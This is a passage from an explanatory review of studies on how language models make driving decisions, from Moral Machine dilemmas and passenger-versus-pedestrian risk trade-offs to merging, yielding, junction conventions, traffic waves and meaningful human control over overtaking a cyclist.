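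The fit is also loose. Size accounts for only half of the variation in the logarithm of $D$ ($R^2 = 0.50$). A different curve, in which each tenfold increase in size lowers $D$ by a fixed amount, fits almost as well ($R^2 = 0.47$). The two curves diverge beyond the largest models tested, so neither is a reliable basis for a forecast. The makers of GPT and Claude don't publish parameter counts, so Takemoto used estimates from published literature for those models.

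A typical chat model needs about 10 billion parameters before it matches the public better than random choice does. This estimate comes from the version of the fit that allows only for size and model family, where the expected $D$ is about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.1 for 10 billion and 0.7 for 1,000 billion. For a model with 2 billion, the size of the one NVIDIA designed to run on board, the fit gives about 1.3. NVIDIA trained its model to drive, so the fit may not apply to it, but the models that match the public's answers best are certainly too large to run in a car.

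Reasoning at length helps small models most. According to estimates in the 2026 study, it lowers the expected $D$ by about 30 per cent at 1 billion parameters and by about 9 per cent at 100 billion. Takemoto concludes that such reasoning may be necessary where computing power is limited. However, the extra words take time to generate, and a car whose brakes have failed has little time.

Release date made no detectable difference once the analysis allowed for size, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period in which to look for a trend. It is also unclear why size matters. Part of the effect could be that larger models are better at recalling the Moral Machine's famous finding that people prefer to save the young. Takemoto argues that they can't have memorised the answers, because the scenarios come from a vast number of combinations, but a model could have read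 about this preference in the many articles on the Moral Machine without having seen the scenarios.

### How sure the models are

A choice between two cases hides how close the decision was. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, looked underneath the answers of 32 open models by reading the probability each assigned to "1" and to "2". If the preferred case has probability $p$, they define confidence as

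$$(2p - 1)^2$$

A model that favors one option 60 to 40 has a confidence of 0.04, and one that favors it 90 to 10 has a confidence of 0.64. There were 1,000 scenarios for each of the nine factors.

Confidence depended far more on the model than on the moral question. Most Gemma models had high confidence on nearly every question, while Llama models had low confidence on nearly every question. People had a firm preference about the number of lives but almost none about swerving, a difference that a model equally confident about both does not reproduce.

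Kwon and colleagues then randomly switched off a small part of each model's attention mechanism, which relates the words of a prompt to one another, while the model answered. With a tenth switched off, $D$ fell for 24 of the 32 models and rose for seven. The best result was 0.52, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had started at 0.69.

Kwon and colleagues read this as evidence that less confidence brings models closer to people, but their breakdown of the uncertainty makes this less clear. The average hesitation within a single scenario barely changed, while the answers varied more from one scenario to the next. This could mean that the models favoured one of the two labels less, or that the noise was changing their answers. Before any disturbance, 18 of the 32 models had a $D$ above 1.2, further from people than the coin, so almost any step towards randomness would improve their scores.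 The gains of the two largest Llama models are harder to explain this way, since they began well below the coin's level, and they fit the idea that those models had been too confident. Still, it would be odd to approve a car that matches the public because part of its network switches off at random, and Kwon and colleagues warn that the added variability could be a risk when the stakes are high.

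### Passengers against pedestrians

In the Moral Machine every death is certain. *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025) used risks of death instead, and considered only conflicts between a car's passengers and the pedestrians in front of it. Each group had two, four or six members, of whom 0, 50 or 100 per cent were aged 5 to 29 and 0, 50 or 100 per cent were women. Passengers faced a 20, 40 or 60 per cent risk of death if the car hit the barrier, and pedestrians a 40, 60 or 80 per cent risk if it hit them. The pedestrians were crossing either legally or illegally. The study gave five models every combination of these eight three-level attributes and one two-level attribute, which made $3^8 \times 2$, or 13,122 scenarios.

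Of the five models, GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Large saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo did so nearly every time. Only GPT-4's choices varied enough for a full statistical analysis.

The models' constant answers don't support Xu and colleagues' description of them as tending to minimise overall harm. In one scenario, six passengers each face a 60 per cent risk of death, or 3.6 expected deaths, while two pedestrians each face a 40 per cent risk, or 0.8 expected deaths. A model that saves the pedestrians in this case is following a rule about who they are, even if it writes that it is reducing harm.

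The researchers fitted a logit model to GPT-4's choices. This is the earlier formula for labellers' choices with only two options, where the value of saving the passengers is a weighted sum of the attributes. GPT-4 was more likely to save the passengers when their risk was higher, and less likely when the pedestrians' risk was higher. With everything else equal, the odds of being saved were about nine times as high for a car full of young people as for a car with none, and about three times as high for an all-female car as for an all-male one.

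These weights can strongly favour one group even when both groups have the same number of expected deaths. Suppose four passengers each face a 40 per cent risk of death and two pedestrians each face an 80 per cent risk. Each group has 1.6 expected deaths, so a rule that only minimises deaths favours neither. A person might save the four because more people are in danger, or the two because each is twice as likely to die. If half of each group is young and half is female, the published weights imply less than a 1 per cent chance that GPT-4 would save the passengers, however the pedestrians were crossing.

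In the lopsided case, with 3.6 expected deaths in the car and 0.8 on the road, the same weights give GPT-4 a 15 or 71 per cent chance of saving the passengers, depending on whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These figures are predictions from the fitted formula, not counts of GPT-4's answers, but they suggest that its preference for pedestrians can outweigh a large difference in deaths.

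The direction of the legality effect is hard to establish because Xu and colleagues describe the variable inconsistently. It multiplies the odds that GPT-4 saves the passengers by about 14. They introduce it in the formula as whether pedestrians are jaywalking, which would mean that GPT-4 is more willing to hit people who break the law. But in describing their decision trees, they assign the variable's high value to pedestrians who obey the law, which would mean the opposite. The first reading is more likely because it agrees with their discussion and with the preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians in the 52-model study.

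The decision trees find combinations of conditions by repeatedly splitting the scenarios on the attribute that best separates the two answers. For GPT-4, the most useful attributes were expected pedestrian deaths, the pedestrians' behaviour and expected passenger deaths. One branch that ended in saving the passengers required more than two expected deaths in the car, no more than one on the road and a fair proportion of young passengers. Gender hardly figured in GPT-4's tree, although it had a clear effect in the logit model. This could happen if gender had a small influence on many decisions but rarely determined the outcome.

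The leading attribute was again expected pedestrian deaths for GPT-4o, but it was the share of young pedestrians for GPT-4 Turbo. Both models nearly always saved the pedestrians, so their trees describe a small number of exceptions and deserve little weight.

### Should a car match the public?

All the studies that use $D$ treat a smaller distance as better alignment, but $D$ measures alignment only with public preferences. These can conflict with the law and expert judgement on crash dilemmas.

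Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry figures appointed by the federal transport minister, issued twenty rules. The ninth strictly prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who create a risk by travelling must not sacrifice people who had no part in it. In the eighth rule, the commission states that a real choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question.

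The commission's rules were guidance, but the European Union has since written part of the idea into law. Its 2022 technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles (published on EUR-Lex) bar the driving system from weighing human lives by personal characteristics. They also require that the protection of people outside the vehicle not rank below that of people inside.

A strict reading of the German rule conflicts with minimizing $D$, because it demands that a model ignore age, gender, fitness and social status. A model that did so and matched the public perfectly on the other five factors would still miss by 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively on these four. Its $D$ would be 0.62, about the same as that of the best of the 52 models. A model can match the public more closely than this only by weighing people by at least one of the four features, so the 0.52 that Kwon and colleagues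 reached requires a preference that the rule forbids.

Many models strongly prefer to spare pedestrians, which raises their $D$ because the public's preference is weak. Yet this strong preference is closer to the commission's view that those who create the risk shouldn't pass it on to others.

Awad and colleagues knew about the conflict over age and did not ask governments to adopt the public's preference. Their argument is about public consent. Officials who give children no special protection will have to explain why, and they should expect a backlash when a car kills children to save adults. This is a good reason to study public opinion, but a much weaker reason to train a model to match it.

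Researchers also dispute whether the survey measured what the public thinks. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed. Half had to choose between groups, as on the Moral Machine, and the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment preferred it.

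In a reply published with the comment by Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's creators pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although a car that treats everyone equally still kills someone. They also cited data from 585,531 visitors who, after judging 13 dilemmas, used sliders to state how much each factor should count, with equality at the midpoint. Equality was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, the number of lives or obeying the law. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have anchored some of the answers, though more than 99 per cent of these visitors moved at least one slider.

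So the two sides agree about gender and fitness, and in effect about status, where the forced choices had suggested a bias that people rejected when they could choose equal treatment. They still disagree about age, which matters for the scores because age is among the largest human effects in $D$. If the target came from the survey that offers equal treatment, a model that ignores age would score closer to people without changing any of its answers.

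People's answers also depend on whether they are thinking as citizens or as passengers. Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, three of the Moral Machine's creators, in which respondents generally approved of cars that would sacrifice a few people to save more, but were reluctant to endorse owning one. People asked what "the self-driving car" should do are answering as citizens. A carmaker whose model matched their answers would still have to sell the car to them as passengers. Robotaxis may ease that conflict, since riders don't buy them, but people could still refuse to ride in them.

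Preferences also differ between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their nine effects and found three clusters. People in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. Those in the Southern cluster, mainly Latin America, France and places with French influence, had a stronger preference for women and for the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally. The worldwide average that serves as the target for $D$ may not describe any of these places. For example, a model with a $D$ of zero would favour the young more strongly than people in the Eastern cluster do. The average also leans towards the countries where the site was popular, and the number of respondents per country in this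 analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125.

The creators answer that the agreement is wide enough to build on. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular respondents differed in how strongly they held each preference, but not in its direction. The creators acknowledge that the sample wasn't representative, since people chose to take part, but argue that it resembles the internet-using public likely to ride in such cars first.

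The most common objection is that these dilemmas will not occur in practice. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* noted when the results appeared that the dilemma in its starkest form is rare, and that safer cars may make it rarer. A car would have to lose its brakes but keep its steering, have no harmless path, and identify everyone in front of it, all within a second or two. Under the German commission's fifth rule, engineers should focus on keeping cars out of such situations.

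Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare the dilemmas are, because drivers who die can't report having faced one and survivors may not have noticed. They add that the car needs some rule even if the case is extremely rare. Both points are fair reasons to have a rule, but they don't justify the attention to nine factors. The rule could be "brake as hard as possible and stay in lane", which doesn't require estimating anyone's age.

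Azim Shariff, another of the creators, has a better reply, because it doesn't depend on brake failures. Over millions or billions of situations, where a car positions itself on the road will lead to more deaths among cyclists or more among passengers, even though the choice seems to raise no moral question on any single journey. Shariff calls this the "statistical trolley problem", as quoted in Inside Science. If moving slightly away from cyclists saved two of them and killed one passenger in every billion passes, a manufacturer would be choosing between those outcomes when it picked a default position, whether or not anyone discussed it.

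By this argument, only some of the survey's questions are relevant to everyday driving. Every planner constantly decides how to divide risk between passengers and people outside the car, and how much the total number of deaths should count. But social status and fitness have no bearing on where a car sits in its lane. A choice between two certain deaths also doesn't show how a model handles a one-in-a-billion difference in risk. Some researchers have trained a model on chosen values and then given it the same dilemmas, but this doesn't show how it handles such small differences either. Asking it about merging, yielding and leaving room comes closer to the decisions it would actually have to make.

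## Merging, yielding and other everyday choices

Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, asked three language models what a car should do in four everyday situations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, all more than a year old when the study appeared. In this open-loop test, each model read a description of a scene, picked one of three options and gave a reason.

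### Three options in four scenes

In the merging scene, the car is trying to join a freeway. It can force its way in, even if other traffic has to brake hard; it can signal and see whether a driver makes room; or it can slow down and merge behind. Bao and colleagues call these options aggressive, neutral and conservative. They varied the weather, the light, the road surface, the space available, the other vehicles and the passenger's urgency. For each scene, they drew 1,500 combinations at random and split them into nine batches, one for each pairing of model and prompt language (English, Chinese or French), so each model answered about 500 cases per scene.

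| Scene | Aggressive | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging into a freeway | Force in: 27% | Signal and probe: 32% | Wait: 41% |
| Another car wants to merge | Don't yield: 14% | Yield if pressed: 23% | Make room early: 63% |
| Following a cyclist | Honk and overtake: 11% | Edge closer: 14% | Stay behind: 75% |
| Pedestrian near a crossing | Keep going: 1% | Slow and probe: 95% | Yield: 4% |

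These totals cover all three models. The columns are only loosely comparable between scenes, because "neutral" means edging up to a cyclist in one scene and slowing down for a pedestrian in another.

To separate the influence of each factor, Bao and colleagues fitted an ordered logit model, a statistical model for choices that have a natural order. It gives every case a hidden caution score

$$y^* = \alpha x + \varepsilon$$

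where $x$ lists the factors in the scene, $\alpha$ holds their weights and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Two cut points, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$, divide the scale of scores. A score below $\psi_1$ produces the aggressive option, a score above $\psi_2$ the conservative one, and anything between them the neutral one. The probability of option $k$ is

$$P(k) = \Lambda(\psi_k - \alpha x) - \Lambda(\psi_{k-1} - \alpha x), \qquad \Lambda(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

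with $\psi_0$ and $\psi_3$ at minus and plus infinity. Suppose the cut points are −1 and 1, and the factors in a case add up to 0. The formula gives a 27 per cent chance of forcing in, 46 per cent of probing and 27 per cent of waiting. If rain adds 1 to the score, the chance of waiting rises to 50 per cent and the chance of forcing in falls to 12.

The weights are hard to interpret directly, so Bao and colleagues report marginal effects. They vary one factor slightly, measure how much the predicted probability of an option changes, and average this over all 1,500 cases. They express the result per standard deviation, which is a factor's typical distance from its average. For a gap in metres, an effect of 0.04 means increasing the gap by one standard deviation raises the probability by about four percentage points. Rain is either present or absent, and when half the cases are rainy, its standard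 deviation is 0.5. Going from sun to rain is then a change of two standard deviations, so its effect is roughly double the published figure.

The model also assumes that each factor acts equally on both cut points. A statistical test rejected this assumption in all three scenes where Bao and colleagues used the model, but they report that every effect kept its direction and significance when they dropped the ordering.

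### Rain, urgency and the language of the prompt

In the merging scene, rain had the largest effect on the conservative option, at +0.311, so a rainy case was about 60 percentage points more likely than a sunny one to end in waiting. Night had an effect of +0.113 and a slippery road +0.090. Rain's effect was more than three times that of a slippery road, which is odd because loss of grip is a large part of what makes rain dangerous. Rain also makes it harder to see, but the models may just have learned how often people write about rain and caution together.

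Passenger urgency had three levels: none, rushing to work, and a medical emergency. An increase of one standard deviation, which is a little less than one level, raised the probability of forcing in by 0.189. Forcing in makes other drivers brake hard, so the passenger's hurry puts people outside the car at risk. A medical emergency might justify that risk, but being late for work hardly does. The statistical model treats the two steps in urgency as equal, so it can't show whether the language models distinguished between these cases. In another experiment, on overtaking a cyclist across a double line, urgency had the opposite effect and made the bolder choice less likely.

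The models also took more risks when their own car was an emergency vehicle (+0.130 for forcing in). The prompts didn't say whether its lights and siren were on. In a preliminary test, switching them on made no material difference, although other drivers depend on those signals to know they should make way.

The choice of language model mattered almost as much as rain. GPT-4o was more conservative than the other two models combined, with an effect of +0.276 on waiting. The language of the prompt had a smaller effect. French raised the aggressive option by 0.069 compared with English, and Chinese raised it by 0.055. The French figure, when doubled, is about 14 percentage points, which is a large effect for a language setting that a passenger or carmaker might change for convenience.

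Bao and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Developers do most of their safety training in English, models break different languages into different units, and French texts may reflect a more assertive style of driving. The researchers can't separate these effects because changing the language changes all of them at once. Poor translation is a less likely cause, since they translated the prompts back into English, got text very close to the originals, and found no differences in tone. However, they used only one template per language, and other wordings might also have shifted the choices.

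When the models were already on the freeway and another car wanted to join, most of the factors from the merging scene affected their choices in the same direction. GPT-4o was again more cautious, though its weight was only about a third of what it had been in the merging scene. The effect of Chinese is unclear because Bao and colleagues' discussion conflicts with their results table. They write that Chinese prompts made yielding more likely than French ones did, by 0.075, but Chinese has a large negative weight in the table, which would make yielding less likely. If the table is right, Chinese was the boldest language in this scene, and their general conclusion that French was the boldest does not hold here. In both the discussion and the table, English prompts produced more yielding than French ones.

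### Cyclists and pedestrians

The models chose to stay behind a cyclist in three-quarters of cases. They stayed behind slightly more often when the cyclist was a child (+0.040) or rode in the middle of the lane (+0.017), and when the prompt was in English rather than one of the other two languages (+0.035). More room ahead made overtaking more likely (+0.029). GPT-4o had an effect of +0.208, about five times the effect of the cyclist being a child.

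One published figure for this scene appears to belong to a different factor. Bao and colleagues report that an emergency vehicle behind the car raised the chance of overtaking by 0.105, as if the models were clearing the lane for it. The ratio of effects to weights elsewhere in the scene suggests that 0.105 is the effect of the car itself being an emergency vehicle, and that the effect of one following behind is about 0.02.

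The general description of Llama as an assertive model also needs qualifying. Every explanation Llama gave in English accompanied a decision to stay behind the cyclist, while DeepSeek's choices varied most. If Llama did the same in Chinese and French, DeepSeek must have made nearly all of the 373 bolder choices. The statistical model does not show this difference because it pools Llama with DeepSeek and compares the pair with GPT-4o. A developer who judged Llama to be assertive from its merging results would have been wrong about how it treats cyclists.

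Choices at the pedestrian crossing varied too little for Bao and colleagues to fit the model. GPT-4o and Llama always chose to approach and probe, slowing down while moving forward to see what the pedestrian would do. The counts given for DeepSeek are 1,428 choices to probe, 17 to keep going and 55 to yield. These add up to 1,500, which is the whole sample for the scene, but DeepSeek answered only about 500 of those cases. Roughly 1,000 of the choices to probe must therefore be GPT-4o's and Llama's, leaving about 428 for DeepSeek. On that reading, DeepSeek yielded in 11 per cent of its cases and kept going in 3 per cent.

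Bao and colleagues interpret the result as a shared priority on pedestrian safety, but the models hardly ever chose the option that put the pedestrian first, which was to slow significantly or stop and invite the person to cross. For the woman looking at her phone 40 metres ahead, probing is close to what a road-safety engineer might want, provided the car slows enough to be able to stop, which the option doesn't specify. Probing is harder to defend as a response to every situation. GPT-4o and Llama also chose it for a child walking towards the crossing ten metres ahead and for a police officer standing beside the crossing 100 metres away. In some of these cases the driver may also have a legal duty to yield. An additional test without fixed options gave broadly similar results, so the wording of the three choices probably doesn't explain the models' preference for probing.

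The study compares the models with one another, not with human drivers, so it can't show whether GPT-4o is too cautious or DeepSeek too aggressive. Each answer is also a single decision about a static scene. Bao and colleagues accept that a planner might soften or block an aggressive choice, and they recommend that ordinary software check every manoeuvre and that the language model choose only among those it has found safe. Such a check could keep a car from forcing its way into too small a gap, but it couldn't settle which of two cars should go first when either order would be safe.

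### Why a junction needs a convention

Two cars approach a crossroads with no signals or signs, and each can slow down or keep going. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, ranks the outcomes. If one slows and the other keeps going, both get through and one loses a little time. If both slow, they still have to work out who goes first, which is worse for both. If neither slows, they crash. The hypothetical payoffs below follow this ranking, with car A's listed first in each cell and car B's second.

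| | B slows | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | −3, −3 | −1, 0 |
| **A keeps going** | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |

There are two stable outcomes, in which one car goes and the other gives way, because a car that changed its choice alone would be worse off. But nothing in the table favours A over B. If both cars run the same software and see the situation in the same way, they will make the same choice and either both wait or both crash. Making the software more considerate doesn't help, since two cars that always give way end up with −3 each.

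The cars could choose at random. Suppose that B keeps going with probability $q$. Car A's expected payoff is $-100q$ if it keeps going and $-3 + 2q$ if it slows down, and these are equal when $q = 3/102$, or about 3 per cent. If both cars keep going with that probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. They will both slow down in 94 per cent of their meetings and crash in one of every 1,156 on average, with an expected payoff of about −2.9 each. Language models may not achieve even this result. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that agents that rely on prompts alone have difficulty randomising reliably.

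A rule such as "the car on the right goes first" solves the problem by using a difference that both drivers can see. One car gets 0 and the other −1, an average of −0.5. "The car on the left goes first" would work just as well, which is what makes such a rule a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) counts driving on the right as a convention, but not eating or sleeping, although everyone does both. Most theories of convention require an alternative that was in some sense equally good. On David Hume's account, people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it too.

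For the same reason, developers can't choose a car's convention independently of other drivers. Suppose a car is programmed to give priority to the right where other drivers give it to the left. When it meets one of them, both keep going if the car is on the right, and both stop if it is on the left. The car's rule is as good as theirs, but it causes crashes and deadlocks because the other drivers don't share it.

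### Did GPT-4 agents develop a norm?

In *Can LLMs Understand Social Norms in Autonomous Driving Games?*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) put language models into a junction game of this kind, an early closed-loop test, though on a very simple map. A red car and a green car moved along two roads that crossed in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid. At each step, GPT-4 received one car's position and total reward and the other cars' positions, then chose "go" or "stop" for that car. It then did the same for the other car without seeing the first decision. Some runs also included up to four background cars with fixed behaviour.

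Before the runs began, the researchers named yielding at the junction as the norm they expected. They counted 48 successes and two crashes in 50 runs without background cars, and 50 successes in 50 runs with background cars, however many there were. From this they conclude that social norms evolved among the agents, and *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* later repeated the finding.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, let alone earlier runs, so nothing could evolve from the first run to the fiftieth. GPT-4's tendency to stop must have come from its training or the prompt. The researchers also treat every run without a crash as one in which the norm held, but an agent can avoid a crash simply because it is trying not to collide. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) objects more generally that many studies interpret agents' convergence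 on one behaviour as a new norm, although quite different social processes can lead to the same behaviour.

The payoffs are also a problem, because a car could lose fewer points by crashing than by finishing its trip. Cars lost 2 points per step whether they went or stopped, while a crash lost them 5 and ended the game. A car next to the junction still needed five moves to reach the end of its road, which would lose it 10 points. GPT-4 nearly always avoided crashing anyway, which suggests that the instruction to complete the trip, or a general aversion to crashes, influenced it more than the payoffs that were supposed to produce the norm.

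The red car stopped early, before reaching the edge of the junction, an average of 1.42 times per run, while the green car never did. If red reliably gives way to green, the cars have settled who goes first by what looks like a convention. The researchers did not test this by swapping the colours, the roads or the order in which the prompt listed the cars, so the pattern could come from some detail of the wording. In one of the two crashes, both cars stopped, red early and green at the edge, and then set off together, so being careful had not determined which should go first.

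Wang and colleagues then removed the penalty for moving, leaving a penalty only for stopping. The red car's early stops fell to 0.48 per run, and successes fell from 48 to 47 out of 50 runs. They describe this as a trade-off between waiting time and safety. The fall in waiting is substantial, but one extra crash could easily be chance.

In their second game, two cars on a two-lane highway could form a platoon, defined as being in the same lane. They did so at least once, and finished without a crash, in 40 to 49 of 50 runs, depending on the number of background cars. But the rules awarded 2 points for a platoon, so forming one required only attention to the reward, not a norm. The cars still had to coordinate, because they would remain apart if both changed lanes at the same moment. Most runs needed only one lane change, and the green car made it more often, but the study again did not test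 why.

Better evidence of a convention would come from a task with several equally good solutions, where separate groups settle on different ones. Research outside driving comes closer. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ashery and colleagues in which large groups of language-model agents spontaneously developed shared naming conventions, which a minority could shift. One name generally works as well as another, so the payoffs alone don't easily explain why the agents agreed on one.

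### Models and people at the same merge

Wang and colleagues left a comparison with people to future work. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) compares language models with people at merging. The researchers used a simulated track where two roads join and neither car has right of way, and for which they already had records of pairs of people driving. OpenAI's o3 controlled both cars in 110 trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro controlled both in another 110. Once a second, the models received the cars' speeds and positions and returned a plan for accelerating or braking. The study tested whether language models can stand in for human drivers in safety simulations, but the results also show how the models negotiate.

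| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials ending in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Trials in which both cars changed speed substantially | 53% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini's average gap was close to the human average, but that figure excludes the quarter of its trials that ended in a collision. o3 never crashed, but it kept more than twice the human distance. In its trials, both cars nearly always adjusted their speed, whereas with people often only one driver adjusted.

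The models also differed from people over who should go first. People, o3 and Gemini all tended to let the other car go first if it was on course to reach the merge well before them. For the same projected lead, however, people were less likely to go first when they were in the faster car. That car starts further back, so perhaps people defer to whoever is visibly in front. Gemini was more likely to go first in the faster car, while o3 showed no clear effect. If Gemini met a person at this merge, each might therefore expect to go first. Mohammad and colleagues paired each model only with itself, so they didn't test this.

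Changing the prompt wasn't a general fix. When the researchers removed the model's previous plan from the prompt, o3's pattern of choices became more human and Gemini's became less human, so engineers can't assume that a prompt tuned for one model will work for another. Removing the instruction to drive like a human cut Gemini's collision rate from 25.5 to 14.5 per cent, which is still about five times the human rate.

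Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, tried to state the human norms explicitly. They had 96 people play 3,456 rounds of a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car on crossing paths. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for every change of speed. Whoever passes first gains 50 points. A collision leaves the car's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

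The researchers then inserted five recent language models into recorded rounds at moments when a player had made a clear decision. This part was open-loop, so they limited each test to two seconds and used a network trained on the human rounds to estimate the likely outcome. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models had a higher risk of collision than people and didn't pass first any more often. The GPT model was safer than people but gave up its turn too readily. Telling the models to put safety first made them all overcautious.

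Yang and colleagues compared good rounds with bad ones and identified three principles. The outcome should become clear early, one player should claim priority while the other gives way, and the player with the advantage in position or speed should go first. To measure the balance between claiming and giving way, they assigned each player an angle, from 0 degrees for pure self-interest to 90 for pure altruism. In good rounds the two angles added up to about 90. When the sum was lower, the players raced each other. When it was higher, both held back, so a player paired with an altruist does better to go than to be altruistic too.

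Adding these principles to the prompt reduced the estimated risk of collision for DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama to below the human level, and they still passed first about as often as people did. For a closed-loop test, the researchers trained small, fast models to copy DeepSeek's choices and had them play live against people. The version with the principles earned a combined score nearly four times that of the plain version, 43 per cent above that of two people playing together, and 12 per cent above that of the version told to avoid risk. When a model played against a copy of itself, it needed the principle about advantage to do well. This is as expected from the crossroads game, because two identical players need a visible difference to decide who goes first.

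Good coordination isn't necessarily fair, however. Even when neither side had an advantage in position or speed, the car in the human rounds was more likely to pass first, and the pedestrian had more to lose in a crash. Yang and colleagues include the car's lower risk among the advantages that players should respect. On a real street, a car that learned this rule would rely on pedestrians giving way because it could hurt them. That may well reduce collisions and delays, but it contradicts the German ethics commission's view that those who create a risk shouldn't pass it on to others.

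### Many cars and local customs

A way of driving that works for one pair of cars may also fail when many cars use it. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) simulated 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long, repeating a 2008 experiment in which human drivers had produced stop-and-go waves without any obstacle. The language model GLM-4-Flash adjusted each car's target speed every half-second. The prompt, which was the same for every car, told it to drive steadily at about 30 kilometres an hour and never hit the car in front. The model's written reasoning regularly covered speed, distance and safety, but the waves still formed. Small differences between the cars' decisions shrank the gaps of about six metres between them until a car had to brake hard.

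At that density, waves appeared once about 23 per cent of the cars, or roughly five of the 22, used the language model. No waves appeared with fewer than half as many cars on the road. The result comes from one model in a design that applied the model's speed changes almost directly, and Qi and Guan expect a controller that smooths those changes to be less vulnerable. They conclude that careful reasoning in each car isn't enough to keep traffic stable, so the software controlling the cars' motion has to do it.

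Driving customs also differ from place to place. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a driver flashing the headlights, which may mean giving way in one city and claiming priority in another. A developer can describe the local custom in a prompt, but according to the survey, it is an open question whether that changes how a car behaves on real roads, especially where the custom is rare in the training data.

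A newcomer to a city usually learns local driving norms by watching other drivers. Current language-model agents seem poor at this. *NormGym* (2026) placed them in simulated communities with unfamiliar norms and found that they learned only from their own violations, not from seeing others keep or break a norm. A car that learned only from its own violations would have to cut in front of people before learning that it shouldn't. Training the agents to predict which actions were permissible, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat.

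## Overtaking a cyclist across a double line

Traffic law sometimes forbids what many careful drivers would do in everyday situations. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on one such situation. An automated car has been following a cyclist for 24 seconds at about 13 kilometres an hour. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid double line forbids crossing into it. The car is 1.8 metres wide and its lane is 3 metres wide, which leaves only 1.2 metres for the cyclist and any gap between them, so the car can't pass safely without breaking the law.

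The scene comes from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on a road with a double line. The researchers tested whether a model would choose differently when its prompt spelled out human reasons relevant to the decision, and whether its choice would then vary with the traffic. Nearly all their evidence comes from open-loop tests, in which the models received still images from the CARLA simulator with a written description and chose between staying behind and overtaking.

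### What the experts recommended

The researchers scored the models against a reference answer taken from earlier interviews. In *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) showed the scene to 18 specialists in automated driving, mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. According to *CARE-Drive*, "a clear majority" of them recommended overtaking.

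The interviews support this less firmly than it sounds. The interviewers asked what the road users would do next and avoided asking directly what the car should do, though some experts volunteered a view. The paper cites six experts who favoured overtaking and one, the only specialist in law, who favoured staying behind. Five others expected a human driver to take over and pass the cyclist, and some of them also thought crossing the line could be justified.

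The experts who favoured overtaking considered not only the time saved but also the stress a cyclist may feel with a car close behind and the delay a slow car causes everyone following it. They supported overtaking only if it was safe, for instance if the oncoming lane was clear or the car could keep enough distance from the cyclist.

The experts also ranked the intentions of three people: the passenger, who wants to be on time; the cyclist, who wants a safe distance; and the policymaker, who wants everyone to stay in lane. Of the 17 who answered, 12 put the cyclist first, five the policymaker, and none the passenger. Suryana and colleagues conclude that an exception to a traffic rule should serve the public good, not just the convenience of the people in the car.

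### Meaningful human control

The test draws on the idea of meaningful human control, which originated in the debate on autonomous weapons (*Meaningful human control*, 2021). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may have good grounds to hold that person responsible for its effects.

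A person can have this kind of control over a car without steering it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as a matter of degree, which depends on how well a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. A lorry appearing in the oncoming lane strengthens the reason to wait, so a car that tracks reasons should become less likely to overtake. A change in the cyclist's jacket should not affect that likelihood.

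A car can respond well to its immediate surroundings and still fail this condition. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes an example from Mecacci, in which a car slows, merges and yields correctly but does not account for the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. To count, a reason must also justify an action, not merely motivate someone. A late passenger may want the car to cross the line without having a good enough reason.

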